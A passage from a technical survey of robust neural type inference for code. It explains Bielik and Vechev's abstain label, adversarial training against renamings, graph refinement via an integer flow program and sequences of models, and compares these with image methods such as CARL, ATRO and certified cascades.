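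Ramakrishnan and colleagues got much better results from adversarial training alone than Bielik and Vechev did. Averaged over four datasets, it raised F1 under attack by 14 points for the word-sequence network and by 6 points for code2seq, which samples paths through the syntax tree. Part of the gap comes from how the two papers measured robustness. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked each method with a single edit drawn from eight kinds and scored the result by F1, which gives partial credit, whereas Bielik and Vechev count a type as lost if any one of hundreds of attempts breaks it. The training also raised F1 on unedited Python programs from 28.9 to 36.2, so some of the gain under attack came from a better model overall.

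Their adversarially trained networks did hold up against longer attacks. Under five successive edits on a Java dataset, the normally trained word-sequence network's score fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while the adversarially trained one's fell from 37.8 to 29.7. Adversarial training can therefore help code models, at least on average scores. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq gained less because one edit may alter several of its sampled paths at once, which is close to Bielik and Vechev's point about dependence on the whole program.

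### Why the abstain label can take over

The loss formula suggests that combining this loss with adversarial training can push a model towards abstaining, though this is a deduction and not an experimental result. At a payoff of 1, the loss depends only on $w$, the probability the model assigns to wrong types, so abstaining on the worst version of a sample adds no loss.

On the renamed program in the first table, $w$ is 0.85, string has a probability of 0.05 and the abstain label 0.10. The gradient of the loss therefore pushes the network towards string with strength 0.28 and towards abstaining with strength 0.57. The search favours versions on which the correct type has low probability, where the abstain label often gets the stronger push. The network reads almost the same input before and after the renaming, so the abstain probability is likely to rise on the original program too. Nothing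 in the loss counteracts this, because it doesn't penalise abstaining on the original either.

The betting formula gives a rough idea of how strong the effect could be. For a group of similar samples, let $r$ be the share on which the network's preferred type stays correct under every edit. If the network stakes the same amount on its preferred type in every version of a sample and nothing on the other types, the formula for unedited samples applies with $r$ in place of $q$, so the network should bet only if $r$ exceeds $1/o$. If all of the graph transformer's samples are treated as one group, its accuracy of 89% would justify betting until the payoff fell to 1.12, while its robustness of 55% would justify betting only until the payoff fell to 1.82. The LSTM on syntax trees had a robustness of 4.18%, so betting would require a payoff of about 24, well above the nine at which the annealing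 starts. These figures exaggerate the effect because a real network can vary its stake between samples and between edits, but they show why a model that edits easily disturb gains little by answering once training takes the edits into account.

Bielik and Vechev first train the network on unedited programs, then continue training it adversarially. They do this for speed, but it should also limit the drift, because if the correct type already dominates on an edited program, the gradients push mostly towards that type. In their early ablation, a graph transformer with the abstain label and adversarial training, but without representation refinement, answered only about 2% of samples correctly. Without adversarial training it answered 2.5% correctly, so this ablation does not isolate the effect.

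### What an abstention should cost

Two methods for images also train the classifier and its abstentions together under attack, and they charge for abstaining in different ways. In the first, by Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, abstaining counts as an error on an unperturbed image and costs nothing on a perturbed one. Their method, called CARL, minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,y)$$

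plus a term that keeps the network smooth. Here $\tilde x$ is a perturbed image on which the network gives a wrong label and does not abstain, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack. One of the two versions of $\ell$ that they tried is $-\log(p_y+p_{\text{abstain}})$, which is exactly the abstain loss at a payoff of 1. The first term makes the difference. A network that gives an unperturbed image an abstain probability of 0.90 and its correct class 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 from that term, whereas the abstain loss at a payoff of 1 would give it 0.05.

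The second method, *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a loss of $c$ to abstaining, whether or not an attack has taken place. Both losses are inside the maximum over perturbations, so an attacker can raise the loss by $c$ just by making the classifier abstain. With two classes, $c$ has to lie between 0 and 1/2. At 0 the classifier can abstain on every input, and from 1/2 upwards it has no reason to abstain, since a guess is right half the time.

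The table puts these costs on a common scale where a wrong label costs 1.

| Method | Abstaining on an unedited sample | Abstaining on an edited sample |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain loss, payoff $o$ | $1-1/o$ | $1-1/o$ |
| Abstain loss, payoff 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CARL | 1 | 0 |
| ATRO | $c$ | $c$ |

The cost of 0.3 that Kato and colleagues used for their neural networks corresponds to a payoff of 1.43 by this conversion. Bielik and Vechev anneal the payoff through that value but do not stop there when the target accuracy is 100%.

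CARL's results on CIFAR-10 support the idea that a model trained without a penalty for abstaining on attacked inputs also learns to abstain on ordinary ones. The table gives percentages of test images for the version of $\ell$ that matches the abstain loss. The last column gives the percentage of images that at least one of six attacks caused the model to mislabel.

| $\lambda$ | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
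|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 |

As the attack term gains weight, errors under attack fall by three quarters, but abstentions on unperturbed images rise from 4% to 45%, even though each counts as an error. Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with an adversarially trained classifier that abstains whenever a small attack, run before it answers, changes its label. With about 30% abstentions, this baseline had 62.9% correct, and 29.2% wrong under attack, making it less accurate but more robust than CARL. They found that CARL had the better trade-off over the whole range, and it doesn't have to attack every input before answering.

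Kato and colleagues tested ATRO mainly on two-class problems, such as recognising whether a CIFAR-10 image shows an airplane. Under their strongest attack, error fell from 32.7% for a network with a reject option but no adversarial training to 16.7% for ATRO. Both networks rejected only about 4% of images, so adversarial training improved the answers more than it changed how often the network abstained. The remaining error is still large, because a classifier that never predicted "airplane" would be wrong on only 10% of images if all ten CIFAR-10 classes were equally common in the test.

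Neither CARL's nor ATRO's penalties fit type inference perfectly. CARL's would suit a programmer who mainly fears wrong types, since the model can abstain after any edit without penalty. But they also fully penalize abstaining on samples whose type the code doesn't determine, which are the samples Bielik and Vechev introduced the abstain label for. ATRO's penalties apply when renaming a variable makes the model abstain, while a small $c$ penalizes abstaining on undetermined types only lightly. Bielik and Vechev's final payoff of 1 penalizes neither kind of abstention, so the model's coverage depends on what it has learned before the payoff reaches 1.

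*Learning to Verify* (2026), which deals with detecting attacks, describes training with a reject option as a balance between clean accuracy, robustness and abstention. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) argues that ordinary adversarial training protects the predicted label but not the uncertainty estimate, so an attack can still make a correct answer look doubtful or a wrong one look safe. Its network has no abstain label and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both how likely each label is and how much evidence supports those probabilities. The training loss combines a classification term on clean inputs with a term that penalises differences between the parameters for the clean and attacked versions of an input.

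That second term discourages forced abstention by raising the loss when an attack reduces the evidence for a correct answer. The method assumes small numerical changes to the input, which programs don't allow. But the comparison needs only two versions of the same sample, so it could in principle be used to train a code model on a function before and after a renaming.

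## Learning which program elements the model sees

Adversarial training alone did little for code models because, according to Bielik and Vechev, every prediction depended on the whole program. Representation refinement, the remaining part of their scheme, removes most of these dependencies. It learns which connections inside programs matter for the predictions and deletes the others before the network processes a program. To predict the type of the `parseInt` call in the colour function, for example, a model needs the function's name and the number of arguments, but not the arguments themselves. Bielik writes the reduced input as `parseInt(_, _)`. Renaming `hex` to `color` leaves this input unchanged, so the renaming can no longer make the model less certain.

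### The program as a graph

Refinement works on the program graph that the GCN, GNT and GGNN take as input. The graph starts from the syntax tree, whose nodes each represent a piece of the program, such as a call, a list of arguments or a name. Each node has a syntactic type and often a value. For example, in a function called `add`, the node for the name has the type "identifier" and the value `add`. Syntax-tree edges join each piece to the larger piece that contains it. The graph also has last-usage edges, which join a use of a variable to its previous use, and returns-to edges, which join a return statement to its function.

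A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the states in steps. At each step, a node receives information from the nodes that have an edge to it, so after three steps its state depends only on nodes at most three edges away. A node with no path to the predicted element can't affect the prediction, so deleting edges can make the prediction independent of entire regions of the program.

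To decide which edges to delete, Bielik and Vechev describe each edge from node $s$ to node $t$ by an edge feature:

$$\phi(\langle s,t\rangle)=\langle\,\text{type of the edge},\ \text{syntactic type of } s,\ \text{syntactic type of } t\,\rangle$$

The feature leaves out the values, so it contains no variable names. The table gives four examples from the colour function, with simplified names for the syntactic types.

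| Edge | Edge feature |
|---|---|
| from the name `parseInt` to the call | syntax tree, name, call |
| from `radix` to the list of arguments | syntax tree, name, list |
| from `16` to the shift `v >> 16` | syntax tree, number, operation |
| from `v` in the shift to `v` in the assignment | last usage, name, name |

Let $\Phi$ be the set of all edge features in the training programs. A refinement $\alpha$ is a subset of $\Phi$, and $\alpha(x)$ is the program graph of sample $x$ with only the edges whose features are in $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ contains the feature for an edge from a name to a call, the network keeps every such edge in every program.

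The rule is local, meaning it looks only at an edge and its two ends. It can't use anything computed from the correct label, because it has to work on new programs whose correct types are unknown. If the decision to keep an edge depended on distant parts of the program, an edit there could change which edges are kept, and the model would again depend on the whole program through the rule.

However, a local rule is coarse. If one prediction needs the edge from `radix` to the argument list that contains it, the rule also keeps the edge from every other name to the list that contains it, in every program.

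### Fewest edges for about the same loss

Bielik and Vechev look for the refinement that leaves the fewest edges while the model's loss stays roughly the same:

$$\min_{\alpha\subseteq\Phi}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}|\alpha(x)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{refined}}\approx L_{\text{full}}$$

Here $|\alpha(x)|$ is the number of edges left in the graph. $L_{\text{full}}$ is the model's total loss over the training samples given the full graphs, and $L_{\text{refined}}$ is its total loss given only the edges in $\alpha$. Both can use the abstain loss and can include the maximum over label-preserving edits.

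Trying every refinement is impossible. With 100 edge features there would be $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, and checking each one would require running the network on the whole training set. Bielik and Vechev replace the condition on the loss with one that is easier to check. They find the nodes that matter for each prediction, then require a path from each of these nodes to the predicted element.

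To find the nodes that matter, the method scores each node by its share of the total gradient, the same attribution score used in the gradient search for damaging edits. Suppose a program has three nodes, with gradients (0.4, −0.2), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0). The absolute values add up to 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

A node counts as relevant if its score exceeds a threshold $t$. Since the scores add up to 1, a threshold of 0.05 allows at most 19 relevant nodes per prediction, however long the program is. Raising the threshold makes the remaining graph smaller.

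### Finding the paths with a flow program

The next step is to choose edge features that connect all the relevant nodes to their predicted elements at the lowest cost. Bielik and Vechev treat this as a flow problem, like sending water through a network of pipes. Each relevant node is a source that produces an amount of flow proportional to its score. The predicted element is the sink, which has to absorb all of it. For a node $v$, the amount $r_v$ is

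$$r_v=\begin{cases}-\text{(sum of all the sources)} & \text{if } v \text{ is the predicted element}\\ \lfloor 100\,a_v\rfloor & \text{if } v \text{ is another node with } a_v>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_v$ is the attribution score and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the predicted element itself has a positive score, the score plays no part, because a node needs no path to itself.

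Let $f_{st}$ be the flow along the edge from $s$ to $t$, and let $cost_q$ be the capacity of edges with feature $q$. The flow program is then

$$\min\ \sum_{q\in\Phi}cost_q$$

$$0\le f_{st}\le cost_{\phi(\langle s,t\rangle)}\quad\text{for every edge}$$

$$r_v+\sum_{s}f_{sv}=\sum_{t}f_{vt}\quad\text{for every node}$$

The first constraint limits the flow along an edge to the capacity of its feature. The second, conservation, requires each node to pass on all the flow it produces or receives. Flow can reach the sink only along edges with enough capacity, so the solver must give capacity to the features along at least one complete path from every source. The refinement consists of all features whose capacity is above zero in the solution.

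All quantities are whole numbers, which makes this an integer linear program. Bielik and Vechev solve it with Gurobi, a solver that their published code requires for refinement. They choose one set of capacities for all the training samples. The training log published with the code lists about 606,000 positions in 1,000 programs and about 224,000 types to predict. With a separate flow for every edge and every prediction, the integer program would have more than 100 million variables, so it would probably have to use only some of the samples or edges.

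Because all samples share the capacities, once one sample needs a capacity of 70 for some feature, every other sample can send up to 70 units through edges with that feature without increasing the objective. The solver therefore tends to keep features that serve many samples. But one unusual training sample can force it to keep a feature that nearly all other samples don't need.

The flow program's objective also differs slightly from that of the original problem, which minimises the number of edges. Suppose a node with a score of 0.6 can reach the predicted element along either of two edges. One has a feature that occurs 5 times in the training programs, and the other has a feature that occurs 50,000 times. Either choice adds 60 to the objective, so the flow program doesn't favour the rare feature, although choosing it would leave far fewer edges. Multiplying each capacity by the number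 of edges with that feature would bring the two objectives closer.

### An example with six nodes

Bielik and Vechev illustrate the method with a graph of six nodes, where the network predicts a label for node 1. Every connection comes from the syntax tree and counts as two edges, one in each direction. Node 1 has type A and node 3 has type B, so the edge from node 1 to node 3 has the feature (syntax tree, A, B), and the edge back has (syntax tree, B, A).

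The attribution scores are 0.3 for node 1 and 0.7 for node 6. Node 1 is the predicted element, so its score is not used. Node 6 is the only source, with $r_6=70$, and node 1 is the sink, with $r_1=-70$. The flow has to travel from node 6 through node 3 to node 1.

| Node | $r_v$ | Flow in | Flow out | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 + 0 = 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
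| 1 | −70 | 70 | 0 | −70 + 70 = 0 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two edges on this path have different features, which Bielik and Vechev call $q_3$ and $q_7$. Each feature needs a capacity of 70, for a total of 140, and all other features can have a capacity of 0. The refinement is therefore $\alpha=\{q_3,q_7\}$.

Applying it leaves one edge that the prediction doesn't need, from node 5 to node 2. Node 5 has type B and node 2 has type A, so this edge has the same feature as the edge from node 3 to node 1, and a local rule can't keep one without the other. The extra edge doesn't affect the prediction here because nothing connects node 2 to node 1 any more. Editing a value at node 2 or anywhere below it in the tree therefore cannot change the answer.

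The extra edge could matter in a different program. If node 2 still had a path to the predicted element, node 5 would also affect the prediction, even though its attribution score was zero. More detailed features, such as the type of the next node up the tree, could distinguish the two edges, but they would make the rule easier to disturb because inserting code above an edge would then change its feature.

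### Why abstaining allows smaller graphs

One refinement has to work for every sample that the model answers, so its size depends on the hardest of them. In the colour function, the types of the constants `1` and `16` are clear from their own nodes, without any edges. Predicting the type of the `parseInt` call requires an edge from the function's name. Predicting the type of `radix` requires edges that show its position among the arguments and which function receives it. A model that must label every position has to keep all these edges, or its loss rises.

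The option to abstain lets a model skip the samples that need many edges. With a payoff of 1, abstaining with near certainty gives a loss close to zero, and the loss can stay there even if the graph around the sample has no edges left. The refinement then only has to keep the edges that the model needs for the samples it answers.

The training log has about 29,000 constants, which make up 13% of the types to predict. After one pass over the training data, an ordinary LSTM was wrong on only seven of them. A graph network could in principle drop all its edges and still predict the types of nearly all constants, abstaining on everything else. It would rarely be wrong after an edit elsewhere in the program, because no other node could affect its prediction for a constant. Predicting more types requires more edges, so Bielik and Vechev train a sequence of models, each with its own refinement.

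### Stopping after a few steps

The GNT also limits its dependencies by stopping early, using a technique called adaptive computation time. After each step $t$, the network computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the node's state $s_t$:

$$h_t=\sigma(W_h s_t+b_h)$$

Here $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The node stops when its halting values add up to at least 0.99, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Its final state is a weighted average of its states so far. The weights are the halting values, except that the last weight is set to make the total 1. For example, if the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the node stops after the third step with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

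Stopping early matters because the number of nodes within reach grows quickly with the number of steps. If every node in a tree has three neighbours, a node can receive information from 21 others in three steps and from 765 in eight. The programs in the training log have about 600 positions on average, so eight steps could cover most of a program.

Edits to a program can change how this mechanism behaves, whereas a refinement stays the same after training. The halting value depends on the node's state, which depends on the names and values around it, so renaming a variable could make a node take more steps and use information from further away. The GNT uses both mechanisms, so information reaches a node only if a path remains after refinement and is short enough for the information to arrive before the node stops.

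### Does the score find what matters?

Using attribution scores to choose the edges assumes that a large gradient marks a node that the prediction depends on. This can fail when a program contains the same information twice. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of 1 and $u+v$, where $u$ comes from the name `hex`, $v$ comes from the call to `substring`, and both are 1. A slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and neither node counts as relevant. Yet deleting the edges to both would lower the output to 0. Real networks are smoother than this, but the gradient still describes slight changes to a node's input, whereas an edit replaces a name entirely.

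Dividing by the total hides how large the gradients were. If a model abstains on a sample with near certainty, all the gradients of the loss at a payoff of 1 are tiny. The scores still add up to 1, and they could make a node look relevant to an answer that the model never gives. Refinement should leave out such samples, or it may keep unnecessary edges.

The more important limitation is that the score measures what the model uses, which may not be what determines the type. If the model predicts that `hex` holds text because variables with that name often do, the name gets a high score and refinement keeps its path. Adversarial training has to teach the model not to rely on the name, and a later refinement can then remove edges the model no longer uses. Bielik and Vechev therefore alternate adversarial training and refinement.

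Other code models rely on the wrong parts of programs. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja et al., 2021) tests whether neural networks that detect security vulnerabilities pick up the relevant code, an ability it calls signal awareness. Suneja and colleagues started with a vulnerable program that a model had flagged and kept deleting pieces as long as the model still flagged it. If the smallest remaining snippet no longer contained the vulnerability, the model must have been reacting to something else. The models found more than 90% of the vulnerable programs, but the figure fell below 60% when Suneja and colleagues counted only the cases where the snippet still contained the vulnerability.

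This test also has a weakness. A snippet with most of its code missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a model may flag it for reasons that don't apply to whole programs. But unlike a gradient score, the test directly checks whether the model uses the right code. The same procedure could test a refined type model. If the model still answered when the code that determines a type had no path left to the prediction, its answer would have to be based on something else.

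### Does keeping a path preserve the loss?

A path from each relevant node is necessary for its information to arrive, but may not be enough. The threshold excludes low-scoring nodes, which can matter together. For example, 100 nodes with scores of 0.004 each account for 40% of the total, but a threshold of 0.05 would discard them all. Deleting edges also changes the states of nodes along the surviving paths, which then combine information from fewer neighbours. The network learned its parameters on the fuller graph and may perform badly on the smaller one.

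Path length can also be a problem, because the flow program penalizes the capacity of each feature but not the number of steps. Suppose a relevant node connects to the predicted element both by a direct last-usage edge and by a path of six syntax-tree edges whose features other samples already need. Keeping the direct edge would add to the penalty and using the longer path would not, so the solver would drop the direct edge. A network that takes only three steps would then never pass the node's information to the predicted element. Limiting path length in the flow program would prevent this.

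Letting the network take more steps only partly solves the problem. *A Systematic Approach to Determining Context Depth in GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Boll, 2026), a master's thesis, describes the trade-off for networks that detect vulnerabilities. With too few steps, a network misses dependencies between distant parts of the code, but with too many it can suffer from oversmoothing, where the states of different nodes become so similar that the network can't distinguish them.

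Bielik and Vechev reduce these risks by continuing to train the network on the smaller graph. Training can adapt the parameters to the missing edges, and the model can abstain if the deletion removed something essential. A bad refinement should therefore mostly reduce coverage and cause few wrong answers. Their results are for complete models, though, so they don't show how much coverage a better choice of edges would have preserved.

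### What edits can do to the smaller graph

A renaming can't change which edges a refinement keeps, because the edge features are defined by only the types of the edge and its two ends, and a renaming changes values, not syntactic types. The last-usage edges also stay the same, because the renaming changes every use of the variable together. Replacing one number with another doesn't affect the edges either. Swapping `true` for `false` might, because TypeScript's syntax tree gives them different types.

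If no name that a programmer could change has a path to the predicted element, the network's input for that prediction stays the same after every possible renaming, a guarantee that no search could provide. The programmer can't rename the function in the `parseInt` call, for example, because it belongs to the language.

When only a few changeable names remain in the model's input, Bielik and Vechev suggest checking every combination of replacements. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this takes 10,000 runs of the model for one name and $10^{12}$ for three, so it works only for very small graphs. They also mention methods that bound a network's output for all word changes at once, but consider it an open problem to make these fast and precise enough for realistic networks.

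Unlike renaming, inserting code creates new nodes and edges. If a programmer adds an argument to a call and $\alpha$ contains the new edge's feature, the refined graph includes the argument and the network may react to it. An insertion can also break a path. Rewriting `v >> 16` as `((2 < 5) ? v : v) >> 16` puts new nodes between `v` and the shift, and the edges to these nodes may have features that $\alpha$ doesn't contain. Dead code that uses a variable can redirect that variable's last-usage edges. These effects are also deductions from the rule, and they suggest that the protection is weaker against structural edits than against renamings.

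Refinement makes structural edits easier to search for, because fewer positions can affect the prediction. It can also be combined with gradient search, so that refinement narrows the choice of positions and the gradients determine the new names.

### Other ways to choose what the model sees

Experts can choose the connections by hand. LambdaNet (2020), a type inference model for TypeScript, uses static analysis to build a graph of how a program's types depend on one another. Bielik and Vechev expect LambdaNet to be quite robust because this graph is sparse, but they did not test its robustness. Siddiqui and Kellogg (2024), in *Nullability Type Inference via Machine Learning*, infer type qualifiers for Java, which are annotations that mark, for example, whether a variable may be null. They compare a type dependency graph from earlier work with a new representation, a pruned syntax tree with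 added information about names.

A hand-made graph doesn't depend on what a network learned, so it can exclude misleading connections from the start. But someone has to redesign it for each task, and a mistake in the design can remove information that the model needs. Information about names may help on ordinary programs while making the model vulnerable to renaming. Bielik and Vechev's method needs less knowledge of the task, since it takes the relevant connections from a trained model.

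A network can also learn which edges to drop during ordinary training. *Improving Robustness for Models of Code via Sparse Graph Neural Networks* (Abstreiter, Bielik and Vechev, 2020) uses this approach, which does not need an external solver. In a common design of this kind, each edge has a gate between 0 and 1, and the loss includes a penalty for open gates. The loss then directly measures whether an edge is useful, so gradient scores are unnecessary, and the rest of the network can adapt as edges are removed.

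A learned gate at 0.01 weakens an edge but doesn't remove it, so an edit on the other side of the edge can still affect the prediction. Only gates at exactly zero make the prediction independent of a node. If the network computes the gates from the nodes' values, renaming a variable might even open one. The flow program avoids both problems because it either keeps or deletes a feature and doesn't use names. Gates that depended only on edge features and closed completely would avoid them too.

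In principle, refinement could also apply to transformers that read code as a sequence of tokens (words and symbols). Such transformers normally let every token receive information from every other token, or from every earlier one. A program graph could restrict this to pairs of tokens with an edge between them, and a refinement could then remove some pairs. It is an open question whether this would make a large pretrained model more robust, since such a model has learned to use all its context.

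Newer work on selecting tokens has other goals. *SparseCoder* (2025) aims to handle long programs, because the computation that ordinary attention requires grows with the square of the length. It combines sparse attention, in which each token receives information from only some of the others, with learned token pruning, which discards less important tokens as the network processes the program. Bielik and Vechev's rule ignores names, but a pruning method that scores tokens by their content might keep different tokens after a renaming, so faster processing doesn't imply more robust predictions.

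*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025) is closer to Bielik and Vechev's aim. It attributes part of the models' vulnerability to spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. A variable's name is often a spurious feature for predicting its type. Deleting edges can't completely solve this problem, because the name belongs to the same node as the variable. Even with no edges left, the model still receives the name `hex` as input when it predicts the type of `hex`, and only training can teach it to ignore the name or abstain.

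## Training a sequence of models, each for the samples the last one declined

A model that combines abstention, adversarial training and refinement makes few mistakes, but it also answers few samples. Bielik and Vechev therefore train further models on the samples it declines. In their scheme, an inner procedure trains a single model, and an outer procedure calls the inner one repeatedly on the remaining samples.

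### The inner loop

The inner procedure takes a set of training samples and a target accuracy, usually 100%. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

```
kept  = all edge features
model = train with the abstain loss, slightly below the target accuracy
repeat:
    new = refinement computed from the model
    if new has at least as many features as kept: stop
    kept = new
    delete every edge whose feature is not in kept
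    model = keep training, now adversarially, slightly below the target
set the threshold so that the answered samples reach the target accuracy
```

The first training run uses unedited programs and full graphs, and its only purpose is to identify quickly which samples the network can predict with high certainty. The flow program then selects the edges to keep, and adversarial training continues with the same network on the smaller graphs.

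Alternating adversarial training and refinement helps because each makes the other easier. After adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the name `radix` when predicting the type of the `parseInt` call, the next refinement can delete the edges that carried the name, unless another sample needs them. The 20 random edits per sample then cover the smaller graph better.

A run might go from 100 edge features to 40, then to 25, and stop when the next refinement gives 25 again. The set can never grow, because flow can travel only along edges that are still in the graph, so the loop must end. It ends with the same set of features that the network last trained on. As the pseudocode is written, the loop would stop before any adversarial training if the first refinement removed nothing, but this is unlikely because the solver will nearly always find a feature to drop.

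Both training steps use a target slightly below the final one because the right graph isn't known at the start. The model may be uncertain about a sample on the full graph but become certain once irrelevant edges are removed. Under a strict target, it might abstain on that sample early, and nothing in the refinement would then favor keeping the edges that sample needs. The threshold at the end restores the strict target.

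The loop does not check coverage. With a payoff near 1, a model can abstain on more samples from one round to the next while its loss stays the same, and the loop would still treat the smaller graph as an improvement. The outer procedure reduces the harm by training another model on those samples.

### The outer loop

```
models = empty list
repeat:
    model = inner loop on the current samples
    write the labels of the answered samples into the programs
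    rest = the samples on which the model abstains
    if rest contains all the current samples: stop
    add model to the list
    continue with rest as the current samples
```

Bielik and Vechev write a label into a program by adding an attribute to the node it labels or overwriting an existing one, such as the node's value. They remove the answered sample from the training set but keep its program, so later models can use the annotation for every remaining sample in it. Edge features contain only syntactic types, so the annotation doesn't affect which edges a refinement keeps.

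In the colour function, the sequence could proceed like this:

| Round | New label | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the call to `parseInt` is a number | the function's name |
| 2 | `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` is a number | the type now written at the call |
| 3 | `v` in `v >> 16` is a number | the type now written at the earlier use of `v` |

The first two rounds are Bielik and Vechev's example, and the third extends it along a last-usage edge. In round 2, the model can learn the general rule that the left-hand side of an assignment has the same type as the right-hand side. The rule works for any function whose type an earlier model has found, so the model doesn't need to know anything about `parseInt`.

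A single graph network could in principle do the same in several steps, by inferring the type of the call and passing it to `v`. But it would have to carry that type in the nodes' states, which also reflect nearby names. In a sequence of models, the second model instead receives the type as an annotation, which is one of nine labels. Renaming `hex` may shift the first model's probabilities a little, but the annotation stays the same as long as that model still predicts "number".

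Bielik and Vechev compare the models to learned rules that one could apply to a program repeatedly until nothing changes, as a traditional static analyser does. The comparison is loose because the first model trained on programs without annotations, so running it again on an annotated program would give it a kind of input that was not in its training data.

### Why the models can't share a refinement

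Predicting the type of the `parseInt` call requires only `parseInt(_, _)`, but predicting the type of its second argument requires `parseInt(_, radix)`. A refinement keeps or deletes the edges from names to argument lists everywhere at once. If both predictions shared a refinement that kept these edges, renaming an argument could change the prediction for the call. If the refinement deleted them, the model would have to guess the type of `radix` or abstain.

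With two models, the first can delete the edges and the second can keep them. The first model has already labeled the call, so it is no longer among the second model's samples and the extra names can't affect the call's label.

A later prediction still depends on more than its own small graph. The label of `v` depends on the annotation at the call, which depends on whatever the first model used to predict it. Over seven or eight models, these indirect dependencies could reach a large part of the program. They are weaker than direct ones, though, because an edit to code that an annotation depends on matters only if it changes or removes the annotation.

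### How much the sequence adds

Bielik and Vechev trained a sequence of 7 models for the GNT and 8 for the GGNN. The sequences answered about 30% of the samples, compared with 17% to 20% for a single model. The additional models together contributed 10 to 13 percentage points, or around two points each. In a program with 160 samples, a sequence would answer roughly 48 and a single model about 30.

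The early version of the paper, which used a graph transformer, reports a similar pattern. With a target accuracy of 99%, one model answered 18% of the samples and a sequence of 12 answered 39%, again about two percentage points for each additional model. With a target of 100%, a sequence of 5 models answered 24%.

In principle, the outer loop determines how many models to train, but the training command in Bielik and Vechev's published code limits the sequence to eight. The GGNN's eight models may therefore reflect that limit, and a longer sequence might have answered slightly more samples.

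These figures support training several models, but they don't show why it helps. Possible reasons include the annotations and the separate refinements. Another is that correct answers that fell just below the first model's threshold may score higher in a new network trained on the remainder. Training the same sequence without writing in the labels would show how much the annotations contribute, but the published comparisons don't include such a run.

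### A last model that always answers

About 70% of the samples still have no label when the sequence ends. Some users would prefer an uncertain type to none, so Bielik and Vechev can add a final model with a target accuracy of zero, which labels every sample that reaches it. This model still benefits from the labels the earlier models filled in. But its refinement has to work for the hardest samples, so it can delete fewer edges, and edits are more likely to change the model's predictions.

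The last model's answers are also much less reliable on ordinary programs. In the early version, the complete sequence labelled 88% of the unedited samples correctly. If the last model followed the 12 models with a 99% target, it must have been right on about 82% of the samples it received. A code editor could mark which model produced each type, so that a programmer knows which ones to double-check.

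Bielik and Vechev also mention a middle course, continuing the sequence with a lower accuracy target once no model can meet the strict one. The target could fall from 100% to 99% and so on, and each label would come with the target accuracy of the model that produced it. A user who wants only reliable types can leave out the last model and hand the remaining samples to another tool.

### What goes wrong between models

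During training, the annotations are the true labels. With a target of 100%, these match the models' predictions on the training programs, because every answer there is correct. With a target of 99%, the true labels replace any wrong answers. A new program has no true labels, so the sequence has to use its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

The training data for later models contains no wrong annotations, so these models can't learn to abstain when they are given one. Suppose the first model predicts that a function called `parseRange` returns a number when it really returns an object. The second model then labels the variable that stores the result a number, with high certainty, because in training a variable always had the type of the value assigned to it. Later models can copy that type to each further use of the variable, so if there are ten such uses, one early mistake could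 cause ten more wrong types.

The high accuracy on new programs suggests that this happens rarely. At about 48 answers per program, the GNT gave one wrong label in every 30 programs and the GGNN one in every 10, if the errors are evenly spread. These rates already include the copied mistakes if Bielik and Vechev tested the sequence with predicted annotations, as they presumably did. A code base in an unfamiliar style could produce more early mistakes, and each could spread.

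One remedy would be to annotate every training program with predictions from a model that had not trained on it. The later models would then train on realistic mistakes and could learn when an annotation is unreliable. They would probably abstain more often, and training would take longer.

When the first model answers a sample, that sample leaves the training set, so the later models never train on any version of it. If somebody then renames a variable and the first model abstains, the edited sample moves on to the second model. The first model has passed the robustness test by abstaining, but the sequence may still give a wrong label. The risk is greatest when the last model has to answer. As written, the pseudocode also adds the annotations before it searches for damaging edits, so later models train as if every annotation survived every edit.

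Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found the same kind of failure in systems that come with proofs. They studied cascades, which try several networks in a fixed order. Each network has a certifier, a procedure that proves that no small change to a given input can alter the network's label. The certificate for the whole cascade is unsound. Even if each network's certifier is correct, an input can be certified as safe when a small change does alter the cascade's answer, because the changed input may get its answer from a different network. For code, too, showing that each model is robust isn't enough, so the search for damaging edits has to run against the whole sequence.

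Image researchers have built a simpler way to divide inputs between networks. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a large, accurate network with a smaller one whose robustness can be proven, and a selection mechanism decides which network processes each image. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 90.1% accuracy and had proven robustness on 27.5% of the images to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel value. Like the last model in the code sequence, the accurate network takes the inputs for which there is no guarantee. It needs no retraining, whereas every model for code trains on what its predecessors left. The two networks also pass no labels to each other, because an image has only one label to predict. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to a method that averages predictions over noisy copies of an image.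 It reached 80.0% accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. This system also certifies the choice of network, which removes the gap that Mangal and colleagues describe, whereas the code models have no such guarantee for their decision to abstain.

### Time, and tasks with one label per program

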